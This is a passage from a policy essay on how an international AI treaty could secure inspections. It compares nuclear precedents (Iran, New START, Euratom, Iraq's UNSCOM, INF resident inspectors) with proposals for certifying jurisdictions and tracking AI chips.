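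A second war began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, almost 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. The Council discussed the matter in late October, when Grossi again asked for access, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. The referral has not changed Iran's position. On 15 November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he also suspected the agency of wanting to find out how well American weapons had worked. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let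 inspections resume* (2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

Iran's refusal is harder to interpret than North Korea's, which followed laboratory results that the North Korean government couldn't explain. Iran may be hiding its uranium, but a state with no weapons programme might also hesitate to show inspectors which of its tunnels had survived while it was at war with a country that wanted to bomb those tunnels.

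### Russia and New START

North Korea, Syria and Iran each faced more powerful states. The refusal that most resembles a future dispute between the United States and China came under the New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at the other's bases.

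The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt. It said that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. The US State Department reported to Congress on 31 January 2023 that Russia was not complying with the treaty. Three weeks later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

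The United States could respond to Russia without approval from any court or council. In March 2023 it stopped sharing its twice-yearly figures on its nuclear forces. In June it stopped telling Russia about movements of its own missiles and launchers, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Inspections never resumed, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

So retaliation was possible between equals, but it didn't restore access, and it left both sides knowing less about each other. They could tolerate that partly because satellites can count missile silos and submarines. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. If the United States and China stopped letting in each other's AI inspectors, both would lose information they would struggle to replace.

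### What a closed door tells an observer

A refusal justifies less suspicion if honest states often refuse too. The effect can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The numbers below are illustrative and aren't estimates of any real state's conduct.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is secretly breaking an AI treaty. Suppose also that a cheating state would refuse an inspection 80% of the time and an honest one 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such states, 100 would be cheating, and 80 of those would refuse. Of the 900 honest states, 45 would refuse. So 80 of the 125 refusals would come from cheats, and the probability that a refusing state is cheating would be

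(0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.64.

One refusal has raised the observer's suspicion from 10% to 64%. Now suppose more of the honest states refuse in order to protect military or commercial secrets.

| Share of honest states that refuse | Refusals by cheating states | Refusals by honest states | Chance that a refusing state is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
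| 40% | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| 80% | 80 | 720 | 10% |

In the last row, honest and cheating states refuse equally often, so the observer learns nothing.

How much a government already suspected the state also matters. If honest states refuse 5% of the time, an ally whose suspicion began at 1% would end at 14%, while a rival that began at 30% would end at 87%. Governments on an international board can therefore disagree about a refusal even if they all reason correctly and in good faith, although alliances no doubt explain a good part of the votes on Iran.

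A large share of honest states might refuse AI inspections, because a laboratory's training methods and finished model files are very valuable to competitors and much easier to copy than a uranium plant. If the check were narrow, such as one limited to the chips' running times, an honest state would have little to protect, and a refusal would be much more suspicious. Treaty drafters who want refusals to count as evidence of a breach should therefore limit inspections to the information needed to check compliance.

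A treaty could punish the refusal itself, as many countries punish drivers who refuse a breath test whether or not they have been drinking. Any refusal would then be a breach, but the severity of the penalty would still depend on the odds that a refusing state is hiding a violation. If honest states refuse 40% of the time, 360 of the 440 refusing states would be innocent of the suspected violation. A government that expects to refuse occasionally for honest reasons won't sign a treaty that cuts off its chip supply each time it does.

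On the other hand, penalties would make honest states refuse less often, so the remaining refusals would be stronger evidence of cheating. Some cheating states might also let inspectors in and hope they miss something, which is still better for the inspectors than being refused entry.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the most developed AI version of this approach. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or projects, by checking whether a country's rules and regulators met an agreed minimum standard for AI oversight. The country's own regulators would normally deal with the companies, partly to give foreign officials fewer chances to learn a laboratory's secrets. The organization could also monitor firms directly for countries that wanted this.

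Participating states would enforce compliance through trade, by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. After a transition period, a country seeking certification might have to write these restrictions into its own law.

That last condition addresses the problem that each country would usually like the others to bear the cost of sanctions, and so countries tend to keep trading with the target. Under this scheme, a country that kept trading freely with an outsider would endanger its own certificate. States would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them as they normally must. The scheme is partly modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and publishes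 a blacklist of countries whose banks others should treat with suspicion.

Certification would require a country to show that it meets the standard. A country that kept inspectors out would fail to do so, and no one would need to convict it of anything. Making certificates expire every year could strengthen this, because a country that blocked the checks would then lose its certificate without a vote.

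The proposal has two serious gaps. The first is that it covers only civilian AI, which leaves out systems built under a state's direct authority for its military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because they expected the serious risks to arise first in the private sector and military arms control to be slower. But a host state would have the strongest motive to refuse inspectors when the project is a secret government one.

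The import ban would also be hard to apply. In 2023, perhaps someone could still have listed the products that relied on a given country's AI. Programmers now use AI to write much of their code, so a literal ban would cover an enormous range of goods, and customs officers couldn't tell which. A narrower ban, covering only access to AI models and cloud services from uncertified countries, would be easier to enforce and would still hurt the companies that sell them.

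### Which consequences would bite today

Withholding chips is the obvious penalty, because few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train leading models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A threat to cut off supply would put strong pressure on the Gulf states, India or most of Europe. It would put less on China, because the United States has already restricted China's chip supply since 2022. Offering to relax those restrictions in return for inspectors' access might work better there. If the United States refused inspectors, Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory stop deliveries, but both rely on it for their security and would be very unlikely to try.

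A chip ban also works slowly, because chips already installed keep running for years. It would threaten a state's future training runs but would not stop the one inspectors had come to see.

Cutting off cloud access is much faster, because a cloud company can close a customer's account within hours, which would stop a training run on rented machines. This would work well against smaller states and against companies, including Chinese ones, that train abroad. It would do almost nothing to a government with its own data centres.

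Losing access to foreign markets could hurt American companies, since they earn a good part of their revenue abroad. If the EU barred the models of any company that had kept inspectors out, the company would lose customers in 27 countries. European firms that rely on those models would suffer too, and Washington would probably retaliate. A ban is a plausible penalty for a company that refuses entry against its government's wishes, but it would do little to get inspectors into a military laboratory.

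If the United States or China refused an inspection, most of the pressure would have to come from the other. Either could close its own sites to inspectors, as the United States did after Russia's refusal, or stop observing a cap on training runs. China could also apply economic pressure, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. Whether any of this would deter a refusal depends on how much the refusing state values the other's restraint. A government that expected to lose the AI race without a treaty would be reluctant to give its rival a reason to leave, but one that expected to win might welcome an excuse to leave the treaty itself.

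### Late, and least for the strong

The main objection is that these penalties arrive too late and bind the most powerful states least. The quickest nuclear referral to the UN Security Council, North Korea's, took 51 days and produced only a request to comply. A large training run takes weeks or months, so a state could finish one in that time. The Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can also veto any sanctions against themselves or their friends. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the latest referral of Iran "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) draws a similar lesson for AI from the nuclear and chemical inspectorates. Both depend on the Security Council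 and individual governments to enforce their findings, and Russia blocked tougher action against Syria over its chemical weapons.

Supporters can reply that consequences don't have to wait for a vote. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a mechanism, known as snapback, for restoring the old UN sanctions. If a party to the deal notified the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help bring them back. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025. The United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council* records that the Council passed no resolution to stop it and that the sanctions returned on 27 September.

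Russia and China could not block the sanctions, so they argue that the procedure was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. By September 2026 the committee that should oversee the sanctions had not met since its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. On 17 September the two countries vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that should have monitored violations (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026)). Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. An automatic rule can restore a legal duty without a vote, but governments can still choose not to comply.

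Snapback may even have kept inspectors out. In early September 2025, with the 30 days already running, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo to resume full inspections. The agreement stalled because of the returning sanctions, which Iran strongly opposed, according to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*. Iran might have backed out even without the sanctions. But once an automatic penalty has taken effect, a state has less to gain by admitting inspectors, unless the same rule promises to lift the penalty as soon as they are inside.

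An AI treaty could improve on snapback by relying on measures that each state controls itself. Chip export licences could lapse automatically if the importing country misses an inspection deadline, and cloud contracts could carry the same condition, so no committee would need to meet. The trigger would have to be a plain fact, such as whether inspectors were inside within 48 hours, because anything that called for judgement would reopen the dispute. States would also need a short period to correct honest mistakes. Even then, a legislature could repeal the condition, and a government could exempt an ally.

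Penalties like these could be quick and painful enough to make most small and medium-sized states let inspectors in. They would do much less against the United States or China, which have data centres of their own. If one of these two refused entry, the strongest automatic response would be to release the other from its cap on training runs. That would need no vote or customs officers, and both governments would take it seriously. But it would also allow the larger training runs that the treaty was meant to prevent, so the other state might prefer to complain and keep to the cap.

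## Third answer: give the international body power to compel

A state can repeal its own inspection law, and a powerful state can accept the penalties for turning inspectors away. If the state itself is the suspect, the authority to let inspectors in has to come from above it. This follows from the legal principle that nobody should judge their own case, since a government that may be hiding a training run also employs the officials who would apply for a warrant and commands the police who would carry it out.

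Power to compel can mean two things, which people often confuse. An international body could have the authority to order a door opened, with the host state's own police carrying out the order. European law already provides for such orders at nuclear sites. Alternatively, the body could have soldiers or police, its own or lent by other states, who would open the door with or without the host state's agreement. No inspectorate has ever had such a force, though a research institute designed one for Iraq in 2002.

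### An order from the Court's President

Under the Euratom Treaty, which six European countries signed in 1957, Commission inspectors check that nobody diverts uranium, plutonium or similar material from its declared use. They have access at any time to all places, data and people involved with the material, as far as their checks require. The Commission must consult a state only before an inspector's first assignment there, whereas in a competition case it must consult the national authority before every inspection decision.

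If an inspection is opposed, Article 81 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to apply to the President of the Court of Justice for an order to carry it out by compulsion. The President has three days to decide. If there is "danger in delay", the Commission can issue the order itself and send it to the President for approval afterwards. In either case, the state's authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get into the places named in the order.

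If a judge has to approve the use of force in a competition case, it is a national judge, and EU law sets no deadline for the decision. Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty gives the decision to a single judge outside every national system. It also doesn't specify who must be opposing the inspection, whereas Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 refers to an undertaking, so the Euratom rule seems to cover refusal by a government too. Hoechst turned inspectors away on 20 January 1987, and the Frankfurt court didn't issue its warrant until 31 March. A rule like Article 81 could have produced an order by 23 January.

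National officials still have to carry out the order. When Britain belonged to Euratom, its High Court could register such an order and then make any further order it thought fit, against anyone, to enforce it. The national court's role was therefore to make the inspection happen.

If a state ignored the order, the Commission could take it to the Court faster than in competition cases. Under Article 82, the Commission can set a deadline for a state to end a breach that inspectors have reported. If the state misses the deadline, the Commission can sue at once, without the formal letters that normally come first. That saves months, but the Court can still only give a judgment against the state.

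It is unclear whether the Commission has ever needed an Article 81 order. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a Commission legal officer, describes the system in detail in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) and mentions no case. She lists eight decisions to punish nuclear operators under a neighbouring article, seven of which were warnings. In the eighth, in August 1990, the Commission placed Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company in Germany, under outside administration. An appeal automatically suspends such a sanction, so the Commission asked the European Court of Justice to order immediate enforcement. The Commission has therefore been willing to use its stronger nuclear powers against a company. Even outside administration depends on the state, because the Commission and the government must agree on who will run the company.

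Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, credits the Commission's combined powers with ensuring that no major diversion has been found since 1958. Kilb worked for Euratom, and the claim depends on how hard inspectors have looked. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, inspectors do not routinely use methods for finding undeclared activities, such as testing the environment for traces of radioactive material. Their record is therefore good evidence that operators keep honest accounts of declared material, but much weaker evidence that nobody has a secret site.

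### Where the order stops

Euratom inspectors may not check material that a state is processing for defence, or has placed in a military establishment after processing it. In practice this exempts France's weapons material, as France is the only EU country with nuclear weapons. The Commission can send inspectors to a French power station and get an order if they are refused entry, but only the French government supervises the material that goes into its warheads. The strongest inspection order in European law therefore does not cover the military work that a suspicious rival would most want to see.

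Euratom's origins also make it hard to copy. The treaty's drafters included safeguards mainly because Europe wanted to buy nuclear material from the United States, then the largest supplier, which insisted on civilian use and on being able to trace what it sold. Some governments also saw the system as a way to stop Germany from building a bomb. The member states therefore accepted an authority above them partly because a supplier had made it a condition of selling them something they needed. The United States is also the leading supplier of AI chips and could set the same condition for its customers, but nobody is in a position to set it for the United States.

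An AI treaty could still adopt the emergency order. The head of the inspecting body would immediately order access and the preservation of records, and an international judge would review the order within three days. This would suit digital evidence better than any procedure that starts with an application to a court.

But the order would work only if the police commander outside the data centre treated it as binding. EU law applies directly in each member state and overrides conflicting national law. Most international rulings have no such force. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, without a law passed by Congress. An international order to open an American data centre would therefore need a national implementing law.

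The order would still be worth having because it would take the decision away from national judges, and a government that did not send its police could no longer blame a slow court.

### Why the EU has no force of its own

Even friendly states have kept the power to use force for themselves. Article 88(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bars Europol from using coercive measures and lets it take operational action only in agreement with the state concerned.

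The Commission proposed a major expansion of Europol on 24 June 2026, but the draft explicitly rules out coercive powers for the agency and still leaves arrests and searches to national police. The plan would raise Europol's budget for 2028 to 2034 to almost €3 billion, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes major overhaul of Europol*. Europol would join investigations from the start and could set up support offices inside states that asked for them, with staff answering to both Europol and local authorities.

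The 27 EU member states share a parliament, a court and, for the most part, open borders. If they will not let a common agency search a drug dealer's flat, the United States and China are very unlikely to let one search a military computing centre. EU states do without a common force because they can usually rely on each other's police. Rivals have more need of such a force, but they also have more to fear from each other's soldiers.

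### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

Inspectors in Iraq had a stronger mandate than any others in modern times. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in early 1991. On 3 April, the UN Security Council passed resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any work on nuclear weapons. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out the chemical, biological and missile inspections, and gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it authorise force and bind a state without that state's consent. It also kept an embargo on Iraqi oil, to last until Iraq complied.

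Iraq obstructed the inspectors almost from the start. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired into the air as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a military site. In September an inspection team in Baghdad found papers on Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme and refused to give them back, so Iraqi forces held 44 people in a car park for four days. In July 1992 Iraq kept a team outside the agriculture ministry for more than two weeks. It let inspectors in only after Council members threatened military action, and the inspectors then found nothing of interest.

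So even a binding order from the Security Council was not enough to get inspectors inside. UNSCOM's inspectors were as unarmed as the Commission's and depended just as much on the people guarding the building. But they also had the backing of governments that had recently defeated Iraq and might attack it again.

With that backing, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agents. The IAEA took apart an enrichment programme that its own routine inspections had missed before the war, and by 1994 it had removed all known weapons-usable nuclear material from Iraq. Iraq hid its biological weapons programme for longer. It admitted to part of the programme in July 1995, after UNSCOM had asked about large imports of material for growing bacteria, and to much more in August, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law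 defected.

Iraq had less reason to cooperate once it could expect sanctions to continue even if it disarmed. Resolution 687 promised an end to the oil embargo once Iraq had disarmed, but in 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, publicly rejected the idea that sanctions should end when Iraq had met its weapons obligations.

At the end of October 1998 Iraq stopped working with UNSCOM. It backed down two weeks later under threat of air strikes, but on 15 December UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left the next day, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The bombing punished Iraq for refusing to cooperate, but it also ended the inspections, and Iraq did not let inspectors back for almost four years. Press reports in early 1999 that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq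 made a return even harder.

### The return in 2002

On 8 November 2002 the Council voted 15 to 0 for resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and gave inspectors the right to enter any site immediately, including Saddam's palaces. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during the North Korean dispute, now headed UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. Inspections resumed on 27 November.

This time Iraq let the inspectors in. UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites in under four months. In January 2003 Blix told the Council that Iraq had given his teams access to every site they had asked to see, promptly in all but one case. Iraq was slower to answer questions about weapons it claimed to have destroyed years earlier. The inspectors' legal rights were somewhat clearer than in the 1990s, but the American and British troops gathering nearby, who numbered more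 than 200,000 by March, probably mattered more.

UNMOVIC found no stocks of banned weapons, though it supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The UN withdrew the inspectors on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

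Both sides of the argument about force can cite these months as evidence. The threat of invasion got inspectors into more places, faster, than eleven years of resolutions had. But the governments making the threat did not wait for the inspectors to finish, and their intelligence was wrong. An army on the border is also expensive and cannot stay there for years, while an AI treaty might need inspections for decades.

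### Inspectors with an army beside them

In *Iraq: A New Approach* (2002), published shortly before resolution 1441, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, proposed a middle course between ordinary inspections and war. The Security Council would authorise a multinational military force, led by the United States, to support the inspectors. If Iraqi guards blocked a gate, troops would get the team through it. The force could also stop flights and road traffic around a site so that nobody could remove evidence while the inspectors were being delayed.

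In return, the plan had the United States promise not to attack Iraq as long as the inspections were working. If Iraq rejected or obstructed them, it would face an invasion. The threat of invasion dealt with a weakness of the 1990s, when the only military response available was to bomb the country from a distance, which didn't get inspectors into buildings.

Early American drafts of resolution 1441 would have allowed armed protection for inspection teams and let outside forces close off the area around a site. France and Russia resisted anything that might lead to war without another Security Council decision. The final text let inspectors declare zones in which Iraq had to stop all movement, but it provided no troops to enforce the zones and UN guards only for the inspectors' own premises.

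Several things probably kept the full plan from being tried. Many in the Bush administration wanted to remove Saddam, and a working inspection force would have taken away their justification for doing so. Other Council members feared that a single exchange of fire at a gate would start the war they hoped to prevent. Iraq would have had to let a foreign army operate on its territory, which it might well have seen as the start of an occupation. There was also less reason to send armed inspectors once Iraq was admitting unarmed ones.

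It is hard to say whether the plan would have worked. The troops would almost certainly have got inspectors into buildings, but by 2002 Iraq was letting inspectors in anyway, and the dispute had moved on to missing records and scientists who would not talk freely. Soldiers can do little about either problem. At a data centre, they could break down the door and stop staff from carrying drives away, but they could not make an administrator hand over a password.

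### What the superintelligence draft provides

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal to use force in an AI treaty. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers argue that building it with anything like current methods could kill everyone. Their proposed treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of large groups of AI chips.

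The draft would let any party request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, with up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. The host state would have to give access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, other states' officials could watch the site and check any person or vehicle leaving it. Both rules are much stricter than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

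The weak point is that an Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an accused state has no vote on whether the inspection goes ahead. The inspected state would also have to approve the individual inspectors.

Scher and colleagues chose this structure because no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, and neither is likely to join a body that could overrule it. A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposes a council that could overrule them. The council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and approves challenge inspections by majority vote, so no country could block one alone. However, ten members must take part for a vote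 to count, so six could prevent an inspection by staying away together. This council would be closer to an authority above the state, so the United States and China would be less likely to sign this version.

Under the US-China draft, a state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If this does not settle the dispute, the Council can require more monitoring, demand that the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These decisions need consensus too, so either of the Council's two founding members could block any measure against itself.

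Protective Actions allow the use of force. A state with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military action. It would normally have to try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first, but not in an emergency. It must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat has gone. It may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for regime change. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action.

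Individual states would use this force to disable a project, so none of this would let an inspector into a building. The draft's list of breaches that justify a Protective Action does not include refusing an inspection, although a refusal would add to the suspicion.

The trigger is also broad, because the draft treats any unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. A company that secretly trained a similar model could in principle expose its country to attack, although the response would have to be proportionate.

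### Vetoes and nuclear weapons

The Iraq resolutions passed because no permanent member of the Security Council was prepared to block them, but the United States or China would veto an order to inspect its own laboratories. The draft would therefore let any party act on its own evidence without first going to the Security Council. It bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

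That gets around the veto but creates a serious legal problem. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, but a training run that might one day produce a dangerous system is far from an imminent attack. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. States could agree not to complain about such strikes on each other, but an AI treaty could not make them lawful against a country that had never joined.

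Nuclear weapons are a harder problem because they make forcing entry nearly irrational. Iraq had just lost a war and had no nuclear weapons. Nobody would send troops to a Chinese or American data centre against the government's wishes, and both governments know it, so the threat would not be credible. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the two countries to be strong enough to bring in or suppress everyone else. That is plausible for a data centre in a smaller state, but not when China or the United States is the suspect. The smaller state would probably give way to a joint demand from Washington and Beijing without a threat of force.

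### The danger of escalation

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that Protective Actions are harmful and escalatory, but they think it is safer to write them into the treaty. Governments that felt threatened enough would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it. With written rules, a reckless government would know in advance what it risked, and a state that struck would have to stay within limits. They consider this deterrence core to the agreement because some governments may wrongly see superintelligence as a prize.

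They are probably right that silence would not prevent strikes. But the rules depend on the state under attack keeping its promise not to retaliate while missiles are landing on its territory. A nuclear-armed government might not be able to tell, in the first minutes, whether the strike was aimed only at a data centre. And if the attacker sat on the Council, it could veto any finding that it had acted wrongly.

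The precedents Scher and colleagues cite are not very encouraging either. They include the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran, and inspectors lost access in both countries afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can take such measures, not that the measures work. The draft would also let one state act on "credible evidence" before anyone else had tested it, and the 2003 Iraq war gives reason to doubt that standard. Many governments and much of the public thought the evidence against Iraq was credible, but inspectors on the ground could not confirm it.

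Whether the risk is worth taking depends mostly on how dangerous the hidden project is. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, and that the war would be as bad as the catastrophe the project could cause. The strike then lowers the total risk only if the project, left alone, has more than a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, because halving a 10% risk removes 5 percentage points, the same amount that the risk of war adds. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a nuclear war would accept the strike at a lower chance of catastrophe.

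Scher and colleagues base their argument on a roughly 10% chance of extinction, a figure they say many experts accept, but that estimate covers all future AI development. A single hidden training run would ordinarily carry much less risk, unless it was close to producing a system that could improve itself. People who had not been inside the building would find it very hard to know how close it was.

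## Fourth answer: arrange access so that no door has to be forced

In this approach, states agree on access before anyone is accused. Inspectors work at a data centre from the time it opens and live nearby, their instruments stay inside it, and the host state keeps its AI chips in buildings it has declared. If a suspicion arose, the inspectors would not need anyone to let them in.

A government can usually block a requested inspection by doing nothing, since it can decline to apply for a warrant or send the police. If inspectors and cameras are already in place, it has to act, for example by cancelling someone's pass, cutting a cable or driving chips out through a gate. Other states can see this and know when it happened. A government that wants to hide its cheating also has to do this before it cheats, which gives other states some warning.

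Honest governments would also have fewer reasons to refuse. The two sides would have agreed years earlier on what the inspectors could photograph and who would accompany them, and the inspectors' presence on an ordinary working day would not imply an accusation. Obstruction would therefore be stronger evidence of cheating.

### The gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union tried this in 1988 at two working arms factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one of the other's plants for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city, and the Soviet team went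 to Magna, Utah, where the privately owned Hercules Corporation made rocket motors. Both teams arrived on 2 July, a month after the treaty took effect.

Neither team could enter the plant it was watching. The inspectors patrolled the perimeter and checked what came out. This was difficult at Votkinsk because the factory still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20. One measurable difference was that the SS-25's second stage was 20 cm longer. The Americans measured the railcars that left the plant and could have eight missile canisters a year opened. The treaty also let them install an X-ray machine, CargoScan, to measure missiles inside closed canisters.

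Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went at the Hercules site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American government put a two-mile double fence around the 185 acres that the treaty covered and built a single road for large loads. The government had to declare every vehicle big enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II, the banned American missile whose motors Hercules had made until 1987. Soviet inspectors then measured the load with a tape and a rod. Anything longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres could be a banned stage.

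Each side's treatment of the other's inspectors depended on how its own inspectors were treated. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up their team's living conditions in Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there to inspect them. The Soviet inspectors got a new apartment complex with a pool and a tennis court. The Americans at Votkinsk lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask a day ahead to leave the site, often without success.

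It is less clear what obliged Hercules to accept this. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* places the legal responsibility for carrying out the treaty solely on the two states. According to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included*, US Secretary of State George Shultz would not name the American plants until the government had notified the companies and members of Congress. That suggests the government chose the sites and then told the owners. An American general later praised the company's "cooperation" after a difficult start. As a defence contractor, Hercules had an obvious interest in staying on good terms with the government. It also gave up fairly little, because the inspectors stayed outside and it had already stopped making the banned motors.

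An AI company would have more to lose, so a treaty could not count on its goodwill. Carnahan, in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*, points out that an American owner with no banned weapons might still refuse treaty inspectors, perhaps to hide an unrelated crime or out of opposition to arms control. As a partial remedy, he mentions requiring federal contractors to consent in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. A company could then sign its consent when it bought the chips, years before anyone suspected it of anything. An American court might not enforce a very broad waiver, but consent to specified cameras and weekly checks would probably be easier to enforce.

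### Three railcars

The arrangement came under strain once. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the Votkinsk plant, and Soviet officials would not let the Americans X-ray it because they did not yet accept that CargoScan was ready for use. They wanted to make sure that the machine photographed only as much of the missile as was needed to measure it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). The railcar stood under constant watch in a building in the American compound for eight days. On 9 March the Soviets moved it out without an X-ray, and sent two more after it that were not X-rayed either.

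The American commander declared that the Soviets had denied his government its treaty rights. He took photographs and had a canister opened. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Federation of American Scientists reports that experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedure, and that the machine was scanning railcars by the end of March.

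This is roughly what supporters of resident inspectors hope for. The Americans knew about the refusal at once, had another check to fall back on, and got their machine working within the month. But both governments wanted the treaty to survive, and they expected to sign a larger one on strategic weapons that year. Three doubtful missiles also mattered little to countries with thousands. In a data centre, an equally long dispute over one instrument could last for an entire training run.

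The INF inspection rights ran out in 2001. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that the American mission at Votkinsk continued because of START, a 1991 treaty on long-range missiles. The mission lasted 21 years, through the collapse of the Soviet Union and four changes of president in Washington. It ended in December 2009 because START expired and the two governments did not provide for resident inspectors in New START.

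### What would stay in a data centre

Inspectors at the entrance of a data centre would learn much less than inspectors at the gate of a missile factory, because a finished AI model can be sent out over a cable, while a missile is too large to leave any other way than through the gate. Proposals for AI inspections therefore concentrate on the chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to keep track of chips. In the simpler one, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that declared chips stay there. In the other, a chip shows its location by answering signals from servers around the world. A prompt answer shows that the chip is close to the server, because no signal travels faster than light. A late answer proves little, since a slow network can also cause the delay.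 The second method needs no visit, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and its owner has moved 5,000 of them, or 5%, to a secret site. The chance that 60 randomly chosen chips are all still in place is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so 60 checks would expose the move about 95% of the time. If the 5,000 came from a national stock of 5 million, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to be equally sure, which is still feasible.

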